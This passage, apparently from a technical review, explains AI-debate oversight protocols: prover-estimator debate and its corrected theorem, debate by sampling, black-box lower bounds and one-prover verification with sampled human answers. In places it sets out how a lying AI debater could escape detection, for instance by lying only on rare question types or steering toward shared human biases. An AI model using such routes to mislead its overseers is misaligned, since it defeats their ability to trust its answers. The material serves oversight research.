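3. The judge's procedure works out what these numbers imply for the current claim and compares the result with the probability Bob gave that claim earlier. If the earlier number was off in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If it was off in the other direction, she loses in proportion. If she said "about right", nobody gains or loses.
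4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim.

After the last split, a person judges the one remaining claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability for it with that verdict instead of with more of his own estimates. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the person's evidence. This stops Alice from making up evidence to suit the debate, much as cross-examination does. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise in every round.

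In the code review example, Alice claims that her change to a program works and splits this into claims about single functions. Bob might give most of these claims a 95% probability of being true, but give only 60% to the claim about a function that handles dates, because that function has no tests. If Alice knows that the function is correct, she picks that claim and says "too low". Bob never argues, so he can't offer a counterexample or a rival answer. He could do so in the 2018 game, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this ability as something a better protocol might restore.

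### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends a false claim, such as that the product of two huge primes is prime. She splits it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the 2018 game, Bob would have to pick one, and he would pick wrongly nine times out of ten.

Here Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% probability of being true. Together these probabilities imply that the main claim is certainly false, as he said at the start, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. The subclaim she picks to continue with is probably true, in which case Bob's 90% is off by 1/10.

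Alice now splits this subclaim into ten in the same way. It had a 1/10 chance of being false, so each new subclaim has a 1/100 chance. Bob gives each a 99% probability of being true, so on a true one he is off by 1/100. After another split he would be off by 1/1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these shrinking errors to explain why Alice's reward is very small. But the stakes rise from round to round, so small errors alone would not protect Bob. He is protected because Alice can't tell whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she says that his 99% is too low, she is right in 99 cases out of 100 and gains 1/100 of the stake each time. In the remaining case she has picked the false subclaim and loses 99/100 of the stake. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, however high the stake is, and saying "too high" does no better.

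### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

Real arguments are less symmetrical, and Alice may have some idea where the flaw is. For example, she may have noticed that her functions for handling dates fail more often than the others. If Bob gives all the functions the same probability, she can exploit this. The soundness theorem states that, for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that already accounts for everything she can notice.

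To make this precise, think of each thing Alice can do as a test. The test looks at a question, at Bob's probabilities and at a list of answers to the subclaims, and outputs a number. The list may contain the true answers, or random answers drawn from Bob's own probabilities. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to an error δ, if for every test within Alice's means

|average output with the true answers − average output with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ.

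The averages are taken over the whole range of questions used in training. Alice's reward in a round is such a test, because she computes it from the same inputs. When the answers are drawn from Bob's own probabilities, those probabilities are correct by construction, so Alice can't gain anything on average. Replacing those answers with the true ones changes her average by less than δ. The proof makes this kind of comparison twice in each round, so she gains less than 2δ per round. Her only other reward is the opening one. Since Bob's opening probability is also indistinguishable from the truth, that reward is about what the share of questions she answers correctly would justify.

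The proof finds such a Bob by online gradient descent, a standard method of making repeated small corrections:

1. Bob starts by giving all 2*^q* combinations of true and false subclaims the same probability.
2. If some test of Alice's can tell his probabilities from the truth by δ or more, he shifts them a little in the direction that the test indicates.
3. He rescales the result so that it is again a set of probabilities.
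4. He repeats this until no test succeeds.

This method is known to need at most on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. In the example, the test "pick the date function and say 'too high'" would succeed at first, and Bob would lower his probabilities for date functions until it stopped working. His probabilities would then reflect Alice's suspicions without his needing to know where the bug is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The finished Bob needs only the list of corrections and the ability to consult Alice's model, not the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training must still find one.

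### Stability

This proof holds for any argument Alice makes. Bob can match her even if her subclaims are intractable or the main claim depends on every one of them. But a lying Bob can spread a large lie over many subclaims, so the guarantee for an honest Alice requires a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

The number ρ measures this. Suppose Bob's probability for every subclaim is within δ of the correct answer, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Then the probability these imply for the main claim is within ρ × δ of its correct answer, and ρ is the smallest number for which this always holds. The subclaim probabilities are marginal, meaning that each concerns one subclaim regardless of the others.

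Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. The verdict changes only if at least 17 of those 66 turn out not to support it, which leaves at most 49. If Bob gives each of the 66 a chance of at most δ of failing in this way, the expected number of failures is at most 66δ. Since a change of verdict requires at least 17 failures, its probability is at most 66δ/17. Bob can reach this limit by saying that the studies fail in random batches of 17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For a large number of studies, two thirds of which agree, ρ is 4.

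| What the claim requires | Failures needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies, and all 99 agree | 50 | 2.0 |
| A majority of 99 studies, and 66 agree | 17 | 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 studies, and 50 agree | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 studies, and all 99 agree | 1 | 99 |

When a claim needs every subclaim to be true, one false subclaim overturns it, and ρ equals the number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust fragile arguments when the judgements behind them are fuzzy. They compare stability with the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to check whether the conclusion holds. But an ordinary mathematical proof also has the form in the bottom row of the table, and people trust proofs even though they need every step.

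### Why a lying Bob can't escape

Suppose the claim about the 66 studies is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 20%. Alice says "too low" and lists the studies. Let the stakes be 1/64 in this round and 1/16 in the next, so that they grow by a factor of 4, which is ρ rounded up.

Bob could now be honest about the individual studies. His probabilities would then imply that the main claim is certainly true, 80 percentage points above his earlier estimate, and he would lose 0.8 × 1/64 = 0.0125. If he instead stands by his 20%, he must make the majority fail with probability 0.8, so his probability for at least one study has to be off by 0.8/3.9, or about 0.21. Alice picks that study. Bob's error is now about a quarter as large, but the stake is four times as high, so he still has about 0.013 to lose. He can keep lying until a person judges the last claim, but this only delays the loss.

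If the claim had needed all 99 studies, Bob could have kept his 20% estimate with an error of about 0.008 on each one. At a stake of 1/16, he would lose only 0.0005 for that error. After three such splits, his error on any single claim would be less than one part in a million, and the person at the end would see almost no error in his numbers.

The same reasoning gives the guarantee for a debate with three splits. Write *e*₃ for Bob's error on the main claim, *e*₂, *e*₁ and *e*₀ for his errors on the claims that Alice picks after each split, and let the stakes grow by a factor of ρ up to a final stake of 1. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest off. In the round with stake 1/ρ³ she gains at least (*e*₃ − ρ*e*₂)/ρ³, because Bob's new numbers can differ from the truth by at most ρ*e*₂. Adding up the rounds and the final judgement gives

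(*e*₃ − ρ*e*₂)/ρ³ + (*e*₂ − ρ*e*₁)/ρ² + (*e*₁ − ρ*e*₀)/ρ + *e*₀ = *e*₃/ρ³.

All the later errors cancel. The opening reward adds (1 − *e*₃)/ρ⁴, so Alice receives at least 1/ρ⁴ whatever Bob does. For *d* splits, she receives at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

This argument also requires Alice to know the correct answer to every subclaim she might pick. Irving stressed this condition in a comment on his and Brown-Cohen's post about the protocol. Without it, one could restate any question in Shamir's algebraic form, where a single lie contradicts the truth at most of the points tested. Everything would then have plenty of independent evidence, but Alice could not work that evidence out.

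### The correction

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote the first version of the theorem. About a year later, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in it, fixed it and became co-authors. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the error came from the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities where the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities. A conditional probability is how likely a subclaim is, given what has happened to the ones before it.

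In the example of ten subclaims with one unknown flaw, Bob can express his view as a chain of conditional probabilities. The first subclaim is false with probability 1/10. If it is true, the second is false with probability 1/9, and so on. If the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. The first version's protocol settled the subclaims one after another by random draws from these probabilities, then started the next round from Bob's probability *given the earlier draws*.

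Suppose Alice always continues with the tenth subclaim. In one debate out of ten, the draws make the first nine true. Bob is then committed to "certainly false" about a subclaim that is true nine times out of ten, so Alice says "too low". In the other nine debates, he is committed to "certainly true" about a subclaim that is false one time in ten, so she says "too high". If Bob answers honestly from then on, she gains on average 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 of the stake, despite knowing nothing about where the flaw is. If the next round starts from the marginal probability instead, Bob is committed to 90% in every debate, and her average gain is zero.

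Marginal probabilities make an honest Alice's position worse because they allow errors to occur together. Suppose again that 66 of 99 studies support a claim and that each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If that chance stays at 1% whatever happens to the other studies, the 17 errors needed to overturn the majority will almost never occur at once. If 1% is only each study's overall chance of being wrong, a common cause, such as a flawed questionnaire used in many of the studies, could overturn the majority in up to 3.9% of cases.

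| | First version (2025) | Corrected version (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limits the effect of errors in | conditional probabilities | marginal probabilities |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff | (1 − ε)/*n* | 1/ρ^(*d*+1) |
| Main factor in the bound on Bob's size | *q* · 2^(2*q*) | *q* · 2^(3*q*) |
| Arguments that need every subclaim | excluded | allowed, with ρ equal to *q* |

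Here *n* is the length of the question in bits, and ε is the size of the errors that the argument must withstand. In the first version, the payoff did not shrink as the argument got longer, as long as the argument's length was at most a fixed power of *n*. For a 1,000-bit question whose full argument has a billion steps, an honest Alice was supposed to receive about 1/1,000. In the corrected theorem, her payoff depends on the shape of the argument and falls with every further split unless ρ is 1.

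The first version required ρ to be below 1, meaning that errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the claim. It included a theorem that this is possible whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement, using John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, which repeats each part and takes a majority vote. With marginal probabilities, no vote can bring ρ below 1, because all the subclaims might fail together. If that happens with probability δ, each subclaim is off by δ and so is the conclusion. Any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims therefore has a ρ of at least 1.

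On the other hand, the corrected version no longer excludes arguments in which errors accumulate. Barnes said in 2025 that the definition then in use ruled out any proof that requires all its steps to be correct. Such proofs are now allowed, but they incur a penalty that depends on the number of steps.

In their acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank the proof checker Lean for refusing to accept one author's "incomplete understandings" of earlier versions of the proof. But they can't have checked the whole first theorem in Lean, because Lean would have rejected it.

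### What the guarantee is worth

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4⁴ = 1/256 of the final stake, while an Alice who always lies can be held close to zero. Training has to detect this gap, and the number of debates needed before a useful signal appears is roughly the inverse of the gap, or about 256 here. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, and checking all of them would take far more work than 256 debates.

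For an argument with ten subclaims at each split, all of which must be true, the guarantee is 1/10,000. The full argument has only 1,000 claims at the bottom, so reading it would take less work. Even for sturdy arguments, the guarantee shrinks quickly with depth. With ρ = 4 and ten successive splits, it is less than one in four million.

The theorem's bound on Bob's size is much further from practice. It contains the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*), because the proof has him keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims. For *q* = 10 this is about ten billion, and he may consult Alice's model at each of those steps. For the 99 studies it is about 10⁹¹, so the bound is useless in the same example that makes ρ look good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a constant that doesn't grow with the question, and in that sense Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's.

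Bob's size also grows with the inverse square of his allowed error. That error has to be well below 1/256, or a dishonest Alice could earn as much as an honest one. Keeping it to a tenth of 1/256 multiplies the bound on his size by about 6.5 million.

These figures come from a proof that covers every possible Alice, and a particular Bob may need far less. In the example of ten subclaims with one unknown flaw, he only had to give each subclaim a probability of 90%. The theorem gives little indication of whether trained models can find good probabilities without much computation, since that depends on the models.

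### Honest arguments that still lose

If an honest Alice has a correct answer but only fragile arguments for it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities and she can't gain from his doing so. The protocol then rejects her argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety and consider it unavoidable, because their protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should lead her to use it if she has one.

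Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and said the protocol does not solve her original examples. She sees the hard part as accepting long, fragile arguments when the debaters understand them well enough to know where a flaw would be. A mathematician who knows a subject can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, and so can find the bad step in a long proof, but nobody can do the same with a list of intervals that might contain a factor. Prover-estimator debate treats both kinds of argument alike if they are equally fragile.

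No one knows how often honest arguments can be made stable. Having many independent reasons for a claim would help, but the judge has to know that they are independent, and asking people about each reason separately can't establish this. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute suggested a test case in the same discussion. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't see, and they argue over whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different, valid proof. The honest debater then has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

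Another reader asked what happens if people share a bias, such as always rating gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she can steer the debate to subclaims where human verdicts contradict one another. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the human judge at the end or for contradicting his own earlier probability estimates. Irving accepted that a systematic bias could defeat the method before the rules of the debate apply. He worried most about using debate to judge AI-written safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

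### A Bob who moves second, and only wins on average

Alice's honest strategy works against any strategy Bob uses. But the proof constructs Bob's strategy only after fixing Alice's, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. In training, Bob therefore has to keep adapting as Alice's strategy changes.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models. Both debaters started from the same billion-parameter Llama model and debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The researchers updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, to imitate a follower reacting to a leader. Larger models judged the claims at the end of each debate.

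Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her model changed little during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to run 120 iterations. In a transcript from the three-billion version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities were all close to 50%.

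Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The models were too weak to split a claim into coherent subclaims, so their debates couldn't test the incentives that the theorem describes. The debates were also shallow, and none of them involved an obfuscated argument.

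The soundness guarantee is also only an average over the questions used in training. Suppose Alice lies only on one type of question, which makes up a thousandth of the total. With ρ = 4 and three splits, these lies lower her average reward by a thousandth of 1/256, or about four parts in a million. Unless Bob's permitted error is smaller than that, the theorem doesn't rule out that lying benefits her on those questions, which may be the dangerous ones.

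Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but they had no proof. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who had corrected the theorem, published a protocol for the same stable arguments with a guarantee that holds for every question.

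## Debate by sampling: a simpler protocol and a proof that it cannot be beaten

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give a probability for every subclaim, and training has to find probabilities that Alice can't exploit. Li and colleagues give him an easier job. Alice labels each subclaim true or false, and Bob picks one at random for closer examination. He can also win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. The new protocol handles the same stable arguments as the old one, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

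### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit ρ for the sensitivity of an argument, and on a rule for deciding a claim from the answers to its subclaims. Alice begins by answering the question. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Her answers must imply what she has already said about the current claim, or she loses.
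2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors in these answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice has to stand by her answer to it.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's verdict; otherwise, Bob wins.

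In the example of the 99 studies, Alice says that 66 of them, a majority, support some claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 "yes" answers are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and lands on a false answer with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. He doesn't need to read the other 65 or know which answers are false.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one false answer among those 50 would overturn the majority. A random pick would find it one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. With a limit of ρ = 4, he can win without doing so by pointing out that any one of the 50 could reverse the verdict.

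Bob can raise the same objection to the obfuscated argument about prime numbers. Alice's argument fails if her answer about any one of the ten intervals is false, so he wins without looking for a factor. An honest Alice whose number really is prime would also lose with this argument, and would have to find one less sensitive to a single error.

### Fractional block sensitivity

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict on the current claim. If she says that 66 of 99 studies agree, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block.

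One way to measure sensitivity is to count how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without overlapping. Here the answer is three, because four blocks of 17 would need 68 studies. The fractional version lets the blocks overlap and count in part. Each sensitive block *B* receives a weight *w*(*B*), and the fractional block sensitivity is the answer to this problem:

maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*, where every *w*(*B*) is at least 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

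Giving all the blocks of 17 the same weight produces the maximum total, 66/17, or about 3.9. When only 50 studies agree, each is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Such a problem has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights *t*(*i*) on single subclaims:

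minimise the sum of *t*(*i*) over all subclaims *i*, where every *t*(*i*) is at least 0 and, for each sensitive block *B*, the weights of the subclaims in *B* add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as fractional packing and fractional hitting. In the packing problem, a liar wants to change the verdict every time while making each subclaim false as rarely as possible, and so spreads the lies over many different blocks. In the hitting problem, an inspector gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of lies that could change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1, and keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. Dividing the weights by this sum, ρ, turns them into probabilities. Bob picks a subclaim using these probabilities, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one from any given set of lies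 that could change the verdict.

The dual gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0, so Bob picks evenly among the 66. The weights are uneven when some subclaims matter more than others. For example, a claim might require that a dataset is genuine and that at least two of three analyses of it find an effect. Alice says that all four subclaims are true. A single lie about the dataset changes the verdict, but it takes lies about two analyses to do the same. The dual gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each analysis a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore picks the dataset with probability 40% and each analysis with probability 20%, which gives him at least a 40% chance of picking a lie if Alice's lies change the verdict. If he picked evenly among the four, he would find a lie about the dataset only 25% of the time.

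Fractional block sensitivity is older than its use in debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit it to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. It equals, up to a constant factor, a quantity that Aaronson had defined for spot checks. There, a verifier has a list of what an input is supposed to contain and reads a few random entries of the real input. The verifier must always accept if the list is accurate and reject at least half the time if the real input would lead to a different verdict. Bob is in the same position with Alice's list of answers. In the corrected paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their stability number ρ is exactly the fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers.

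### Why a lie is caught

If Alice answers the main question wrongly, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), whatever her strategy. The proof starts with any round in which she has answered the current claim wrongly and her answers to the subclaims pass both checks.

1. At least one of those answers is wrong. If they were all right, the agreed rule would have given the right verdict on the current claim.
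2. Let *B* be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly. Reversing just those answers would make them all correct and change the verdict, so *B* is a sensitive block.
3. The dual weights in *B* add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice has given a wrong answer to the claim that the next round is about, and the same reasoning applies again.

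After *d* rounds, the probability that the debate has reached a claim Alice answered wrongly is at least (1/ρ)^*d*. The person's verdict then contradicts her. If she fails a check along the way, she loses sooner. The proof holds however much computing power Alice has, and Bob never has to know whether a subclaim is true.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing each debate. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single defeat exposes the lie. After about 4,700 debates on the same question, a liar's chance of never losing falls to 1%. By comparison, the full argument, with 99 subclaims at every split, has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

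| What every claim in the argument requires | ρ | ρ⁵ | Claims at the bottom (99⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies, and 66 agree | about 4 | 1,024 | 9.5 billion |
| A majority of 99 studies, and 50 agree | 50 | 312.5 million | 9.5 billion |
| All 99 studies | 99 | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |

A person judges one claim in each debate, so 4,700 debates take 4,700 human verdicts. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one verdict, as Li and colleagues point out, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion claims.

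The calculation also assumes that the human judges never make mistakes. If they misjudge 1% of the final claims at random, an honest Alice loses about 1% of her debates, and a liar who does as well as the theorem allows loses about 1.1%, so a single defeat no longer proves that Alice lied. Telling the two apart with 99% confidence would take about 250,000 debates, even if the judges' error rate were known exactly.

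### Advantages over prover-estimator debate

The number of debates needed is of a similar order in the two protocols. Prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and the new protocol catches a liar with probability 1/ρ^*d*. The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in Bob's task and in the kind of guarantee it gives.

For the 99 studies, the earlier theorem's bound on Bob's size included a factor of about 10⁹¹. Now he picks a number from 1 to 66. His task can still be hard for more complicated rules, because the dual has one constraint for each sensitive block and there may be close to 2^*q* blocks. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the answer without heavy computation.

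The new guarantee holds in the worst case, meaning for each question separately. If Alice lies only on one rare type of question, she has the same minimum chance of being caught there as on common questions. These arguments don't need the average-case analysis that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed necessary.

Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, in place of the earlier Stackelberg equilibrium. They report no training experiments.

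Honesty is Alice's dominant strategy only if she has an honest argument within the limit. If exactly 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, she loses at once by reporting this count, so she does better to exaggerate. If she says that 66 studies support the claim, 16 of her "yes" answers are false, and Bob catches her 24% of the time in a one-round debate. If she gives the wrong answer and says that 66 studies don't support it, 17 of her "no" answers are false, and he catches her 26% of the time. The protocol can therefore hardly distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when the evidence is this evenly split.

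If Bob knows which answers are false, he can do better in a single debate by picking one of them than by sampling. Allowing this is safe because an honest Alice wins whichever subclaim he picks. Over enough repeated debates, sampling beats every liar almost surely, so the extra knowledge gains him very little.

### A limit on every black-box protocol

Li and colleagues then ask whether a better protocol could use less than ρ^*d*. They answer no, and to make this result as strong as possible, they combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, has no time limit and can exchange any messages with Alice. The only restriction is that the checker can ask the oracle representing human judgement at most *m* questions. All the questions at the bottom of the tree are different.

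The theorem applies when every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. For any such checker that asks *m* questions, another possible set of human answers reverses the correct verdict on the main claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To keep its error probability at or below ε for every possible set of answers, a checker therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions. With ρ = 4, five rounds (*d* = 5) and an error rate of 10%, that is about 820 questions.

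The proof uses the liar's weights from the packing problem. The simplest case is a single split in which 66 of 99 studies agree and the checker may ask about one study:

1. The checker asks about each study with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most 1.
2. On average, a group of 17 among the 66 studies receives at most 17/66 of this total. Some group of 17 must therefore receive no more than that.
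3. Reverse people's verdicts on that group. The majority disappears, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no".
4. Alice goes on arguing exactly as before. The checker can notice the change only if it asks about one of the 17 studies, which happens at most 26% of the time.

In a deeper tree, the proof finds a group at the top that the checker rarely looks into, then rarely checked groups beneath each of its members. Each level contributes a factor of 1/ρ. This multiplication was already known in query complexity, where Kulkarni and Tal list it among the measure's basic properties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan imply a bound of the same order.

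The theorem rules out any large saving from longer debates, better questions to Alice or a judge with more computing power. It also shows that debate needs stable arguments within this model, a question that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open.

The lower bound applies mainly to the debaters' work, and less to human labour, because it counts Bob's questions to the oracle together with the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, each of Bob's predictions of human judgement would count as a question, although people answer at most one. Bob could use the same method here by rehearsing the debate a few thousand times against a copy of Alice, checking the final claims against his own predictions, and then leading the real debate to a false claim he had found. If Alice gave the same answers as her copy, a person would have to judge only one claim.

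It also concerns a particular tree of subclaims. For example, the intervals that might contain a factor of a 617-digit number form an enormous and very sensitive tree, but the Miller–Rabin test quickly determines whether the number is prime without using that tree. A different argument for the same conclusion may be far easier to check, and the protocol depends on Alice finding it.

### Proofs in which every step matters

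A step-by-step proof is the worst case for sampling. Every claim in it needs all *q* of its subclaims, so ρ equals *q*. The number of debates needed is of order *q*^*d*, which is also the number of steps in the full proof, so Bob would do just as well by checking steps of the proof at random.

Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the halving used in the 2018 game. For a proof of *T* steps, halving lowers ρ to 2, but reaching a single step takes log₂ *T* rounds, and the product of that many 2s is *T* again.

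Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if problems fell neatly into those two groups.

But some of the tasks that motivated debate fit neither group. Reviewing a contract of 1,000 clauses requires human judgement, and the contract may be acceptable only if a lawyer would accept every clause. A computer can't check fairness in Lean, and a black-box protocol needs on the order of 1,000 questions to find a single bad clause.

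Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make a lie about one clause easier to find. If five people judge each clause and all approve, three would have to change their minds to overturn the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity of the whole contract is then 1,000 × 5/3, or about 1,667, compared with 1,000 when one person judges each clause.

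### Opening the black box

The lower bound depends on being able to reverse people's answers to any set of questions without changing any of their other answers. Real judgements are more regular, so the answer to one question is evidence about many others. A lawyer who objects to one clause, for example, will probably object to another with almost the same wording. If all the questions at the bottom of the tree are the same, one answer settles them all, so the theorem needs the assumption that they differ.

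A protocol that used such regularities could do better than the bound. Chen and colleagues study the case where the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, so that its values at some points constrain its values everywhere else. They show that one question to the oracle is then enough, even when the conclusion depends on every answer, provided that the liar has only polynomial time. They see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. But nobody has shown that human judgement has this kind of structure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the algebra behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to people, but they hope that some weaker assumption about people will be enough.

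They also suggest exploiting Alice's limits. The lower bound allows her unlimited computing power, whereas a real Alice can solve only about the same problems as Bob. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites discouraging precedents, namely proofs that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations with a black box, even when the liar's computing power is limited. Those proofs concern a verifier without a truthful second debater, so they don't settle whether Bob's own knowledge could make efficient checking possible.

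## One prover instead of two

In every protocol so far, the judge needs to read only a little because Bob looks for the lie. Chen and colleagues want to remove Bob. They think debate needs two equally able models, a real incentive for the two to oppose each other, and truthfulness from at least one. Truthfulness worries them most, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any model.

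The theorems about debate do leave this gap, since they don't cover a debate in which Alice lies and Bob doesn't challenge her. A zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to expose her, but researchers can find out whether he learns to do so only by training the debaters.

Without Bob, however, no efficient protocol works for every computation that consults a black box, because a result may depend on every answer the black box gives. Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which checking a few answers is enough.

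### Checking a sample of human answers

A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If 66 of 99 studies support a claim, a majority still supports it after any 16 answers change, so ε is about 16%. This condition is similar to, but cruder than, the bounded sensitivity used in debate by sampling.

The protocol separates human judgement from the rest of the computation. Once Alice has written down what people would say, the remaining steps have code that everyone can inspect, and the usual proof techniques work again. The most efficient version uses cryptography:

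1. Alice runs the program, predicts each human answer, and lists all the questions and answers.
2. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a hash function. Changing an entry afterwards would change the fingerprint, unless she could find two lists with the same one, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.
3. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint that leads the program to her result. For this she uses a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which takes the verifier very little time.
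4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to people. If any answer differs from Alice's, she loses.

If her result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on any list that supports it must be wrong. For the 99 studies, the verifier checks 13 entries, and if 17 answers on the list are wrong, it misses all of them about 9% of the time. Checking 13 entries would still be enough for 99 million studies divided in the same proportions.

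Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against a liar with unlimited computing power. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which a verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects lists that are far from having some property. Robustness ensures that a lying Alice's list is far from the truth. But one question may depend on an earlier answer, as when a lawyer's view of one clause determines which clause to examine next. Alice could then switch between several nearly correct lists, so she first has to send a checksum of each batch of answers. The number of human answers grows with the number of batches, and the verifier's computing time grows with the length of the list.

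Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness of human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes would overturn doesn't mean much. But the definition counts all answers equally. Suppose a claim holds only if a dataset is genuine and a majority of 999 studies agree, and 666 of them do. One wrong answer about the dataset overturns the result, so ε is below 0.1% and the verifier gains nothing by sampling. Debate by sampling handles this case easily, with a sensitivity of about 5, because Bob can check the dataset more often than the other answers.

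The protocol also assumes that people always answer a question the same way. If 1% of their answers differ unpredictably from Alice's, an honest Alice fails a check of 13 answers about 12% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches. The verifier also needs a description of the program, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that people can't specify.

### One question to a polynomial

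Their other condition is that the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. Alice constructs a polynomial *G* whose value at *i* is the program's *i*-th question, and a polynomial *F* that is supposed to equal 𝒪(*G*(*z*)) at every point *z*. She commits to both and proves that these questions and answers produce her result. The verifier then picks a random point *u*, gets *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*) from Alice, and asks the oracle one question to check that *F*(*u*) = 𝒪(*G*(*u*)).

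One question is enough because two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. If the program sends the oracle a million questions and the oracle has degree 100, a false *F* agrees with the correct polynomial at no more than 100 million points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of picking one of those points at random is less than one in 10³⁰.

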